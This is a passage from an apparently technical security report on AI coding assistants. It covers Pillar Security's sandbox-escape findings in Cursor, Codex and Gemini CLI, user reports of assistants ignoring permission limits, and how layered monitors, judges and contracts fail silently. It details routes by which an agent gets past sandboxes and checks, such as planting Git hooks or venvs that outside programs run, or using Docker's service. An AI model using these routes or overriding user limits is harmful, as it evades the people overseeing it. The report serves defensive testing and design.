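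### Pillar Security's findings

In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security published seven findings on Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that the agent rarely had to break a sandbox directly. Usually it only had to write a file that a program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe.

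| Product | Layer that failed | Assumption it depended on | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Sandbox | Its list of forbidden macOS features is complete | Google accepted the report but rated the flaw hard to exploit |
| Antigravity | Secure Mode | The editor won't run task files that the assistant wrote | The same |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Sandbox | No service outside it will act for the assistant | Three different answers |
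| Cursor | Sandbox | The Python extension won't run programs that the assistant has changed | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | Sandbox's rules about paths | Git's settings are always in a folder with the usual name | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hook system | Hook settings in the project come from the user | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex | Permission rules | A Git command with a harmless name only reads | Fixed in 0.95.0 |

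Independent records confirm several of the fixes. *CVE-2026-73217* (2026), in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), covers the Python flaw, and *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), covers the hooks. Pillar sells a product that monitors these handovers between programs, so it has a reason to emphasise them, but the vendors' advisories support most of its account.

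The hook flaw arose because Cursor could read hook settings in the format of a competitor, Claude Code. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found that the assistant could write such a file and Cursor would run the command in it when the assistant finished its turn. Cohen attributes the flaw to designers who protect their product's main settings folder but forget the folders they support for other products. Each additional format an editor supports therefore adds files to R.

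The finding that affected three products involved Docker Desktop, which runs containers and includes a background service with wide access to the user's files. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the sandbox stopped the assistant from writing to the home folder, but not from asking the service to do it. All three sandboxes refused everything not explicitly permitted, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommend. This didn't help, because the sandboxes' rules covered the assistant's own process and the service ran as a separate process.

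Cursor fixed the problem in version 3.0.0, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026). OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid Lisichkin for the report, but classed it as informational, because Codex now denies access to such services unless the user allows it. Google's Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk. Lisichkin's tests had network access switched on, which is not the default in Codex or Cursor. But programmers often need network access to download packages, so anyone relying on these sandboxes should also test them with it switched on.

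Lisichkin explicitly instructed the assistants to carry out the attack, because that is easiest to reproduce. So the tests show that a hostile model can cross the boundary, but not how often an injected instruction would lead a current model to try.

These are unlikely to be the only such flaws. *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber) also reports recurring weaknesses at trust boundaries in five assistants, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot.

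### What users report

A July 2026 study of Reddit posts suggests which failures programmers notice. Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Impossible to hide secret*, used a language model to search 1.1 million posts from forums about AI coding tools, then checked the candidates by hand. They kept 446 posts about security or privacy. In 16.5% of the 297 posts about security (about 49), the assistant had ignored a limit set by the user. One user reported that Claude Code had started committing changes without asking, despite a setting that required permission. Another found that Cursor had edited files on its ignore list.

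The 16.5% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often assistants ignore limits. The study has no count of sessions, and people seldom post about a limit that worked. The share would fall if users complained more about something else, even if assistants ignored limits just as often. It also can't be used to rank products, since Cursor, which appears in the most posts, is also among the most discussed.

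The category combines failures of the model to follow instructions with failures of ordinary code. If the user writes "never push code" in a prompt and the assistant pushes anyway, no guarantee has been broken, because instructions don't guarantee what a model will do. But a guarantee may have been broken if the assistant runs a command that an approval setting should have stopped, since ordinary code enforces that setting. Akhond and colleagues put 8.4% of the security posts under broken explicit constraints, 7.1% under unauthorised commands and 2.0% under ignored permission settings, with some posts in more than one group. These groups don't separate the two kinds of failure either. Most reports are unverified, although the team reproduced one in which GitHub Copilot read a file of passwords that its settings excluded.

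Some relevant posts may be missing. The team checked 300 posts that the model had rejected and found no mistakes. But if the model had wrongly rejected one post in 1,000, it would have missed about 1,100 relevant posts, more than twice as many as the study kept.

The study probably undercounts the failures described in this section. Deleted files account for 28.3% of the security posts, and programmers notice missing files quickly. But when Git runs a program that the assistant planted earlier, the programmer may not notice, or may not connect it with the assistant. The low share of posts about prompt injection, 2.7%, is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

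### Restricted mode and malicious extensions

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, tries to protect users from hostile projects with a feature called Workspace Trust. Its *Workspace Trust* documentation explains that a new folder opens in Restricted Mode, which disables or limits assistants, the terminal, automated tasks, debugging, some project settings, and extensions. The user can still read and edit the code, and can enable the restricted features by declaring the folder trusted.

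This protects the user while they inspect an unfamiliar project, but does much less once an assistant starts working. Restricted Mode disables assistants, so the user has to trust the folder before using one. That trust then covers whatever the assistant writes there, although the user based it on their judgment of the project's earlier authors. A user can also trust a parent folder, which extends trust to every project placed inside it later.

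Restricted Mode can't contain a malicious extension, because the extension's author decides how it behaves there. According to Visual Studio Code's guide for extension authors, *Workspace Trust*, each author declares whether their extension supports Restricted Mode fully, partly or not at all. The editor disables an extension if its author declares no support or makes no declaration. But a malicious author can declare full support, and the editor will then run the extension without a sandbox and rely on it to restrict itself. Microsoft warns that Workspace Trust can't stop such an extension from running code.

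Protection against malicious extensions therefore has to come earlier. According to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*, Microsoft's marketplace signs extensions, and the editor uninstalls any that Microsoft has confirmed as malicious and added to a block list. A signature shows that nobody altered the extension after publication, but not that its author is honest. Companies can go further by permitting only approved extensions or running a private marketplace, as *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) describes.

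#### The trust dialog

Attackers have used project task files against programmers. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Jamf described such attacks, and that a member of the VS Code team replied that Workspace Trust exists to prevent them but users bypass it when they click through the warning.

That is accurate about the mechanism, but many users were always likely to click through. In Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* (2021), which introduced the feature, Microsoft acknowledged complaints that the dialog was large and reappeared for every new folder. The team had first tried a quieter notice that appeared only when the user needed a blocked feature. The current default is close to that first idea, since new folders open in Restricted Mode with a banner and no dialog. Users who ignore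 the banner stay protected, whereas they could get rid of the earlier dialog by trusting the folder.

In Plaskett's review, the command-line versions of Claude Code and Cursor asked the user about trust when they started in a new folder, but Cursor's desktop editor had workspace trust off by default. Plaskett found that vendors generally accept responsibility for code that runs before the user has granted trust. Until version 2.1.90, Claude Code had a flaw of this kind that let it run a program from the project folder before the user answered the trust prompt. Once the user has granted trust, vendors treat harmful settings that came with the project as the user's responsibility, though they still fix sandbox escapes.

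### Repairs and their cost

Vendors can stop a coding assistant from writing files that other programs trust, make those programs check what they read, or run those programs in the assistant's sandbox.

#### Protected configuration files

The easiest fix is to make known configuration files read-only for the assistant. Cursor's list, as Plaskett printed it in May 2026, includes Git's hooks and settings, the editor's task and settings files, and settings in Claude Code's format. The operating system enforces the list for sandboxed commands, so it can guarantee protection for those files. The programmer has to give an extra approval when they want the assistant to set up a task or a hook, which doesn't happen often.

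Lists of forbidden files tend to have gaps. Cursor protected Git's settings in version 2.5 but needed another fix in 3.0.0 because Git can keep them in a folder with a different name. Plaskett also lists past flaws in which an unusual spelling of a path, or a link to another folder, bypassed the protection. Cursor's list also exempts the project folders for rules, commands, skills and agents, which contain instructions for the assistant. Unless another check applies, an injected instruction could cause the assistant to save it there and read it again in the next session.

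No such list can include the source code, because the assistant's job is to write it. Liu and colleagues found that attacks could succeed even with the assistant's terminal access disabled, because the assistant could put harmful commands into code that the programmer later runs. If the programmer runs the project's tests outside the sandbox, the assistant's code runs there too.

#### Checks when a program reads the file

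The program that reads a configuration file is well placed to block the file's effects because it acts last. For hooks, Cohen suggests that the editor ask for approval and show both the command and the file it came from. Cohen's other suggestion, running the hook in the same sandbox as the assistant's other commands, is better. It adds no dialogs, though a hook that needs wider access will fail until the user grants it.

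An approval has to cover everything that will run. If the user approves a command that starts a script in the project, the assistant can change the script afterwards. Hashing both the command and the script, as a host application could do for skills, would catch the change, but during active development the user could see an approval dialog every few minutes.

Every program that reads project files also needs this repair. Different organisations maintain Git, the Python extension and Docker, and by default none of these programs can tell whether a person or an assistant wrote a file. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording who created each file, so that the programs could treat the assistant's files more strictly. Until the programs do this, a vendor may have to switch off the automatic reading. For the Python flaw, Pillar Security's *The sandbox let me edit a venv and something else ran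 it* gives two options, disabling the extension's automatic search for Python programs or blocking the write. Without the search, programmers would have to select the right version of Python for each project themselves.

#### A separate machine or container

The strongest fix is to put the assistant, the editor's extensions, Git, the build tools and the tests into one virtual machine or container. Git may still run a program that the assistant planted, but that program can reach only what is inside, so the vendor no longer needs a complete list of dangerous files. The guarantee depends on the isolation working and on what the programmer shares with the virtual machine or container. Sharing the home folder or access to Docker's background service would defeat the guarantee, and an attacker can use any credential kept inside.

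Other controls often switch off in a container. Visual Studio Code automatically trusts a running Docker container, and Barbaste and colleagues found that Hermes skips its check for dangerous commands in a container unless the container shares a folder with the host machine. These defaults are reasonable for an empty container, but not for one that holds the keys to a company's servers.

If the programmer copies the whole folder back when the work is finished and opens it in a trusted location, the planted files come with it. Transferring the work as Git commits is safer, because commits don't include Git's hooks or local settings. They do include the editor's task files, so the programmer should open the result in Restricted Mode and read the changes to configuration files before trusting it.

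Daily work gets slower because someone has to install the tools twice and keep both copies up to date. A program that needs a phone, a graphics card or a company login may not work inside at all. For a personal project with backups and no valuable credentials, protected files and a sandbox are probably enough. A programmer whose machine can release software to customers has a much better reason to accept the inconvenience.

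## Combining guarantees from several layers

Every guarantee described so far depends on conditions that some other part of the stack has to meet. For example, a container protects the programmer's machine only if nobody shares the home folder with the container. Several such guarantees together secure the property a user cares about only if the layers meet each other's conditions. When they don't, the system can fail silently, meaning that the property is violated while every layer correctly reports that it kept its own rule.

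### The assume-guarantee rule

Engineers who verify large systems often write a component's promise as a contract (A, G), which means that if the assumption A holds, the component guarantees G. With ⇒ for "implies", the rule for combining two layers is:

if A₁ holds, and A₁ ⇒ G₁, G₁ ⇒ A₂ and A₂ ⇒ G₂, then G₁ and G₂ both hold.

Designers tend to skip the middle step, G₁ ⇒ A₂, which requires layer 1's guarantee to discharge layer 2's assumption, or make it true. If nothing discharges A₂, layer 2's contract may still be correct, but nobody can conclude from it that G₂ holds.

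The small sending program that holds the mail credential involves three contracts:

| Layer | Assumption | Guarantee | What discharges the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | No attacker has administrator rights or a usable kernel flaw | The agent cannot read the sending program's memory or files | The machine's administrator |
| Sending program | The agent cannot read its memory or files, or click its button | It sends only messages that the user approved | The operating system for memory and files; nothing for the button, if the agent controls the mouse |
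| Mail provider | Only the sending program holds a valid credential | All mail from the account comes from the sending program | The operating system for that copy of the credential; the user for any other copies |

The last column shows where the promise could fail. If the programmer once gave a backup script its own mail password and the agent can read that script, the provider will accept mail from the agent even though all the software is working as designed. The chain also has to end in an assumption that no software guarantees, which here is that the administrator and the user are careful.

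### Circular assumptions

Two layers can each rely on the other to make the same check. Suppose the mail server asks for confirmation through MCP, and its author assumes that the editor shows the question to a person. The editor's vendor wants fewer dialogs, so the editor accepts these confirmations automatically. The vendor assumes that servers have already refused any mail that needs a person's decision. Both contracts are correct as written, but the server sends mail that nobody approved.

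In symbols, the two contracts are G₁ ⇒ G₂ and G₂ ⇒ G₁. Both implications are true even when G₁ and G₂ are false, so they don't prove either guarantee.

Some circular dependencies between layers are harmless because each layer relies only on what the other has already done. For example, an editor and its command-line version might share a permissions file, and each writes only valid rules as long as every rule it has read so far is valid. If the file starts out valid, the first write is valid, so the second is too, and so on. This reasoning works for safety properties but not for liveness, because if two programs each wait for the other to start, neither ever starts.

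A designer can find circular reasoning by drawing an arrow from each assumption to the guarantee that establishes it. Any loop in the arrows needs either a step-by-step argument, like the one about the file, or a layer that does the check without relying on the others.

### Two monitors in series

Suppose a company places two monitors between the agent and the mail provider. One enforces the mail promise, P₁, and the other enforces P₂, a limit of 50 messages a day. Each monitor can only allow or refuse an action.

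Two monitors, one for safety property P₁ and one for P₂, together enforce both properties if each checks a proposed action against the actions that have actually taken effect. Let e be the sequence of those actions. At the start e is empty, which satisfies both properties. A new action a takes effect only if both monitors allow it. The first allows it only if e followed by a satisfies P₁, and the second only if that sequence satisfies P₂, so the new sequence satisfies both. If either monitor refuses, e stays unchanged. The argument works for any two safety properties that allow the agent to do nothing, whatever the model outputs.

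The proviso matters if, for example, P₁ instead requires an audit record before every mail. The first monitor allows the agent to write the record, but the second blocks the write because the log file is outside the project folder. If the first monitor receives no notice of this, its state still shows the record as written. Both monitors then allow the mail, and it goes out without an audit record even though neither monitor did more than allow or block actions.

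The designer can prevent this by having the second monitor report its refusals to the first, by ending the run after any refusal, or by using only properties that still hold when actions are removed from a run. The mail promise and the daily limit are such properties, because removing a message from an acceptable run never makes the rest unacceptable.

#### When a later layer changes the action

The argument also assumes that the approved action is the one that takes effect. Ordinary mail software can break this assumption in several ways:

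- **Rewriting.** A company gateway adds a hidden copy to an archive address, so the message that leaves differs from the one the user approved.
- **Retrying.** The gateway resends a message after a dropped connection, and the colleague receives two mails for one approval.
- **Splitting.** The gateway turns one approved message to 60 people into 60 separate messages. The monitor that enforces the limit of 50 counted one.

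Splitting can also defeat a later filter, for example if each half of a private key looks harmless by itself.

Monitors that can change actions are harder to combine in general. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), which concerns industrial control computers, cites a proof that enforcement does not compose for regular properties in general, whether the monitors run in series or in parallel. (A regular property is one that a machine with finitely many states can check.)

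For mail, the simplest solution is to compare the message with the approved one after the last layer that can change it, as the sending program does. Otherwise, every layer after the comparison has to guarantee that it forwards each message whole, unchanged and at most once.

### Safe parts that are unsafe together

Some properties concern a combination of abilities that no single component has, as in the attack that needed both a file-reading and a web-fetching MCP server. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) calls this capability chaining.

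*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) uses a small example to prove that safe components can form an unsafe system. If a forbidden capability requires two others at the same time, two agents that each have one of them are harmless alone but dangerous together. The paper concludes that better component design cannot fix this, which is true for checks that look at one component at a time. A monitor that handles both agents' actions can still block the combination, so the result is a reason to put the check at a point that both agents' actions pass through.

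*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by accident in agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools. In the paper's example, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another adds a bank account that the group may use. Bob gets access to the account only if both updates are made.

The team ran each task with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. It counted only pairs in which the first three runs were safe and the agent could still do its task with each update alone. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, 22 of 157 such pairs were unsafe together, compared with 19 of 1,243 on a broader benchmark, so the rate depends heavily on the tasks. The team also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though each update and each pair was safe. Testing every pair would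 therefore miss some failures, and the number of sets of three grows with the cube of the number of updates. All the tests used one open model, Qwen3-32B, and none involved an attacker.

### Information flow

The argument about two monitors does not cover properties that compare runs, such as "private files never influence the contents of an email". In *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties* (1988), Daryl McCullough showed that two systems that each prevent leaks of secret information on their own can still leak it when connected.

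In a simplified version of McCullough's example, two programs send each other a random number of confidential filler messages, and the first program also receives secret messages from outside. When they stop, each publishes whether the total number of confidential messages it sent and received, including any secret ones, was odd or even. Either program's answer alone reveals nothing about the secret messages, because the random filler could have made any total odd or even. But once the programs are connected, both count the same filler, so their totals differ by exactly the number of secret messages. If one program publishes "odd" and the other "even", an observer knows that at least one secret message arrived.

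John McLean later studied which connections cause this problem, in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed under Selective Interleaving Functions* (1994). Properties of this kind generally still hold when systems run side by side or pass output forward along a chain, but generally not when feedback lets a system's output affect its own later input. An AI agent is a feedback loop, since the framework puts each tool's result into the next prompt. Separate proofs about a browser, a mail server and a file server therefore do not show that an agent using all three keeps secrets. For example, the browser's same-origin policy can hold while the agent carries data between sites.

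The stricter rule against sending labelled data avoids part of the difficulty, because it is a safety property and the argument about monitors applies to it. But the rule works only if every layer passes the labels on. If one server returns plain text without them, a later check will allow the text to be sent.

### What a refusal reveals

A monitor's refusals can carry information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives an example in which an injected instruction tells an agent to read a protected password file. The monitor refuses with "permission denied" instead of "file not found", so the agent learns that the file exists. It then emails the attacker "shadow file exists on this host". A check that tracks only data from successful calls allows the email because it contains nothing from the file.

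Adding more layers can leak information. Even if each new monitor enforces its own rule perfectly, its refusals go back into the agent's prompt. An attacker who tries many files can learn from the pattern of refusals which ones a company protects.

Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) handles every tool call in a separate process and passes it through four layers of checks, any of which can refuse it. ARM also keeps a graph of calls, results and refusals. After a refusal, it links the refused call to the next one and blocks that one too, because the refusal may have influenced it. This is why ARM blocks the mail in the example.

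ARM stopped all three of the attacks Chinaei constructed, each check took less than a millisecond, and a deliberately simple baseline stopped none. These results don't show how well ARM would work against real attackers or how many harmless calls it would block. Because ARM links a refusal only to the next call, an attacker who waits may get past it. Chinaei does not claim that ARM stops all leaks of this kind. ARM can guarantee that it checks every call only if the operator routes all calls through it.

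A partial remedy is to give the same answer for a protected file and a missing one, so that the agent cannot tell them apart. For very sensitive data, the operator can end the session after a refusal, which also meets the requirement that no monitor act on an outdated record.

### The arithmetic of layered checks

Many layers, such as classifiers and model judges, are mitigations with a measured miss rate. Suppose two checks each miss 1% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.01% of attacks (1% × 1%) get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second check adds nothing and 1% still get through.

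*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the exact formula for the cases in between. If the checks miss with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With two checks that each miss 1%, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Both checks miss | At least one joint miss in 1,000 independent attempts |
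|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.014 | 0.024% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 66% |
| 0.43 | 0.44% | 98.7% |
| 1 | 1% | Over 99.99% |

If two checks each miss 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, an attacker with 1,000 attempts still has nearly a one-in-ten chance of getting past both. Correlation between the misses quickly reduces the benefit of the second check. A correlation of 0.1 makes joint misses about eleven times as common as they would be under independence. Even a correlation of 0.014 more than doubles them, and very few tests are large enough to detect one that small.

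The formula assumes that both checks examine the same input. If the first check rewrites a prompt before passing it on, the second check's measured miss rate may no longer apply.

### Do model-based checks fail together?

Model judges tend to miss the same attacks. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a check should have blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, they would both miss 1.1% of these actions, but they both missed 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4%, and the rules and one of those judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

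Yang also converted the joint miss rates into the number of independent layers that would produce them. Any two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. Judges from different companies did little better. For example, a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was equivalent to 1.26 layers.

Other studies of language models reach similar conclusions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more correlated when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, so adding a second judge may help less when both judges are more capable. Using a different kind of model may not help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*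 (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

Comparing the judges' answers does not reveal a consistent error that two models share, because such an error produces no contradiction (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

The results for rules plus a judge are encouraging but need some caution. Yang developed the rules and had tuned or patched them on two of the three data sets. On the third, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions, so even if the rules and the judge missed actions independently, the rules would let through about half of what the judge missed. Yang's statistical tests found no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish independence. No attacker in the study adapted to the checks. Someone who has read the rules could word a dangerous action to avoid every pattern, then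 keep rewording it until the judge accepts it too.

A check's accuracy alone is also a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, they missed 20% fewer dangerous actions, but the judges already caught all the additional ones that mattered to the stack. Anyone choosing a second check should therefore run both checks on the same cases and count the attacks that pass both.

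### Are three layers of contracts required?

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026), a position paper, argues that a safe agent needs at least three layers. Each layer's guarantee establishes what the next layer assumes. The paper's example is a care robot that visits residents and brings them water. The first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies before the robot observes anything. The second checks whether the robot may operate in its surroundings. The third limits the robot's speed and force as it moves.

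The argument depends on when information becomes available. The instructions exist before the robot starts, the state of a corridor is known only once sensors have measured it, and the robot's path exists only while it moves. A check made before the relevant information is available has to rely on guesses about it. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages either leaves one kind of safety unchecked or "implicitly reconstruct[s]" the three stages inside one component.

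That last clause weakens the claim considerably. A single program that checks at all three times counts as having three hidden layers, so no working design could be a counterexample. The argument still supports checking at the right times, and it gives a reason to keep the stages separate, because an auditor can then test each one.

The proof uses three layers because it concerns a robot, and it assumes that an agent can be in an approved environment and still fail through its movements. An agent that only sends mail has no movements to check, and the sending program can compare the complete message with the user's approval in one place, just before sending it. The requirement to settle permission before observing the world would also cause a problem for this agent, because the summary that the user has to approve doesn't exist until the agent has read the web page. The mail guarantee relies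 on a different set of three layers.

The paper also calculates the guarantee when every layer has to succeed. With redundant checks, one success is enough to stop an attack, but the robot is safe only if all three layers do their jobs. With illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, it is safe at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 77% of the time, however the failures are related, and 78.7% of the time if they are independent.

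One of the paper's other bounds is wrong. The paper adds the probabilities that pairs of layers fail together and presents the result, 83.0%, as a lower bound on safety. This is an upper bound, because it exceeds the true value by the probability that all three layers fail at once. The paper's exact calculation from the same inputs gives 82.6%, so a company that certified a robot with this bound would overstate its safety.

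### Does each phase need exactly one layer?

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) makes a similar claim about software agents. It divides an agent's work into input processing, decision making, action execution and state update. Exactly one layer guards each phase: a filter for incoming text, a check on proposed tool calls, limits on tool privileges, and a mechanism that restores an earlier state after an attack. Lin and colleagues argue that these four layers are necessary and sufficient.

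Lin and colleagues' own design does not follow that rule. The input filter runs on the user's request and again on each tool's output. The privilege limits and the check on tool calls both examine the same proposed call, and the privilege limits come first to avoid running a model judge unnecessarily. Protection for the agent's memory lies outside the four layers, although they list it as the main defence against one of their six threats. These choices are sensible, but they mean that phases and layers do not match one to one.

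The results do not show that covering every phase is sufficient either. In tests on 200 tasks, with and without attacks, SafeHarness covered every phase, but 28.74% of runs were still unsafe in one set-up with a DeepSeek model. This was a useful reduction from 51.18%, and larger than the reduction from a safety instruction in the prompt, which left 40.67% unsafe. In a set-up where a second agent reviewed the first, the prompt instruction did slightly better on one measure, with 62.3% of attacked tasks completed safely compared with 59.4% for SafeHarness.

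The layers also share information, so a miss by the input filter can make a miss by the next layer more likely. When the filter flags a text, the next layer sends the resulting tool call to a model judge. If the filter misses the text, a tool call that looks low-risk may pass on simple rules alone. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that model judges may share blind spots. Restoring an earlier state also cannot recall an email that has already been delivered.

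### Conditions for combining guarantees

| Condition | Silent failure when it is missing |
|---|---|
| Something discharges every assumption, without an unsupported circle | Each layer relies on another to ask the user, and nobody does |
| The approved action takes effect whole, unchanged and at most once | The log shows one approved mail, but the provider delivers a different one or two copies |
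| Each monitor's record matches what took effect | A monitor allows a mail because of an audit record that another monitor refused |
| One layer enforces each rule about combinations | Two servers make permitted calls that together leak a file |
| No program trusts files that the agent can write, unless it checks them first | The sandbox permits a settings change, and a program outside runs the attacker's command |
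| Every layer passes on the labels of private data | A later check finds no label and lets the data out |
| Refusals reveal nothing sensitive, or later checks take them into account | A harmless-looking mail reports which files the company protects |
| Someone has measured how often the checks miss the same attacks | Two judges both mark an attack as safe, and their agreement looks like confirmation |

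## Testing a claimed guarantee and keeping it true after changes

The silent failures described so far produce no error messages, so someone has to look for them. A tester can do that only if the guarantee is written down precisely enough to show what would breach it.

### A form for writing down a guarantee

The form needs six entries:

1. The property, worded so that a monitor can decide whether a run violates it.
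2. The layer or layers that enforce it.
3. The paths to the effect that those layers cover, and the known paths that they don't.
4. The assumptions about other layers.
5. The person or organisation that keeps each assumption true.
6. For each assumption, a test that would expose a breach.

The closest published precedent is *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that a bank record a limited claim about each agent it runs, in a form that a tester could disprove. Each profile covers one deployment, identified by its model version, framework and settings, tools and MCP servers, credentials, environment and accountable owner. The claim fails if the documentation names a control that is missing from the running configuration. It expires either on a fixed date or when something important changes, so the form above should also include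 a date and version numbers.

Hsu and colleagues distinguish between claims that the bank only asserts, claims that somebody has tested in the bank's own environment, and claims that an independent assessor has tested. Anyone judging a vendor's guarantee can ask which kind it is. The proposal is still a working draft.

### Following the paths out of the company

Suppose the programmer's editor now contains a company's private source code, and the company wants to promise that no repository content leaves the company without approval. "Leaves the company" can mean that the content reaches a machine the company doesn't control. "Repository content" has to include paraphrases, so it is safest to treat everything the agent sends after opening the repository as repository content.

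The editor, its extensions, the assistant, the shell and both MCP servers run in a virtual machine that shares no folders or clipboard with the rest of the computer. The small sending program that holds the mail credential runs outside the virtual machine. A firewall, also outside, lets the virtual machine connect only to the sending program and to a company proxy, which forwards requests to the model provider and to a list of documentation sites. Finished work leaves as Git commits, which the programmer reads before passing them on.

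The mail server has to submit each message to the sending program, so the guarantee of user approval covers this path. A user who overlooks a paragraph that gives away a secret has still approved the message. The program should refuse any attachment it can't display, because the user can't approve an attachment without seeing it.

An injected instruction can make the assistant use the page fetcher to request a URL that contains a piece of source code, and whoever runs the site can then read the code in the server's log. The proxy blocks requests to sites that are not on its allowlist, but it can't reliably tell a search term from a piece of code in a request to a listed site. The allowlist should leave out sites where visitors can post, because an attacker could collect the code there.

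Any shell command can try to open a connection, and the firewall refuses it whichever program makes the attempt. The firewall also has to refuse name lookups, because looking up a made-up name under an attacker's domain delivers that name to the attacker's server.

**Editor features.** Extensions may report usage to their makers, and the IDEsaster research showed that some editors contact addresses named in project files. These features run inside the virtual machine, so the firewall blocks their connections without anyone having to list the features. Some will stop working, and each exception the company makes opens another path through the firewall.

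**Model provider.** The framework puts source files into the prompt and sends it to the provider's servers, so the promise fails on the first turn, even with no attacker and every control working. Even the strict set-up in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), meant for testing models without their usual safeguards, leaves a connection to the model open. That set-up keeps the access keys outside the test environment, which is also important here because an agent that could choose the key could send files to an attacker's account at the same provider. The proxy should therefore add the company's key and remove any other.

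A provider may also offer tools such as web search that run on its own servers. The company's firewall can't block those searches, so the company has to switch the tools off in its account.

| Path | Covered? | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server | Yes | Whatever the user approves |
| Page fetcher | Destination only | Content inside requests to listed sites |
| Shell | Yes, for all other destinations | The same requests that the page fetcher can make |
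| Editor features | Yes, for all other destinations | The same |
| Model provider | Destination only | Everything in the prompt |

The deployment can guarantee the weaker property that no program in the virtual machine can send data outside the company except to the model provider under the company's account, to the listed sites, or in messages that the user has approved in full. The firewall, the proxy and the sending program can enforce this without recognising repository content. The company approves the provider and the listed sites in advance, but does not approve each piece of content sent to them. To keep the original promise, the company would have to run a model on its own machines and either remove the page fetcher or have the user approve every address it fetches.

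The rest of the form lists what the weaker property depends on.

| Assumption | Who keeps it true | Test that would expose a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine can connect only to the proxy and the sending program | The company's administrator | Try to contact a test server on the internet from inside, by every available protocol |
| The isolation software has no usable flaw | Its vendor; the administrator installs updates | Supervised escape attempts, though a pass doesn't settle the matter |
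| The proxy accepts only the company's key | The administrator | Send a request with the key of a second test account, then check that account's usage |
| The provider runs no outside tools for this account | The provider; the administrator, through the settings | Ask the model to search for a page on the test server, then check the server's log |
| No other mail credential is within the agent's reach | The programmer and the mail administrator | Compare the mail provider's record of sent messages with the sending program's log |
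| Nobody runs the assistant's code outside before reviewing it | The programmer and whoever runs the build server | Submit a harmless commit whose build script contacts the test server |

The last assumption is easy to miss. Many companies have a build server that automatically compiles and tests new commits, often with internet access. A script that the assistant wrote could send the repository out from that server without going through the virtual machine's firewall.

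### Running the tests

In most of these tests, a script should replace the model, as in the probes of approval and cancel controls. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of BMW and Amazon Web Services, describes tests that replace the model with prepared answers, record each step the agent takes, and compare the record with the expected one. The tests can run automatically after every code change and block a release if one fails.

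To test the company's guarantee, the script would directly request the worst calls, such as fetching an unlisted address, mailing a file to a stranger or opening a connection from the shell. Every component below the model should be the real one, or the test will miss errors in how the components connect. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning agent deployments, likewise requires tests to use the actual integration path.

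The tester should check what arrives at the receiving end. Kohl and colleagues check the agent's own record, which is good for finding bugs, but a leak through an editor extension would never appear there. It is better here to put a unique marker string in a repository file and search the test server's log for that string and its common encodings.

Scripts test only the escape paths their author thought of. To look for others, the company can ask a capable model to find a way out of the sandbox. Anthropic now recommends this before any test of a model without its safeguards. The model first studies the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt closely, and it runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

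Switching off one layer at a time shows which layers the guarantee depends on. The company should do this on a copy that contains no real source code.

| Layer switched off | Expected result | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The editor's permission dialog | Nothing new gets out | The guarantee depends on the dialog, although the form doesn't list it |
| Proxy | All web requests fail | Some program has a direct connection |
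| Sending program | No mail leaves | Another mail credential exists |
| Firewall | The marker reaches the test server | The test can't detect a leak |

The last row checks the test itself. If the marker fails to arrive even with the firewall off, perhaps because the test server is down, none of the earlier passes is evidence that the firewall works.

### What zero failures prove

Suppose the company runs 300 trials and nothing gets out. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of 300 passes is

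(1 − p)^300,

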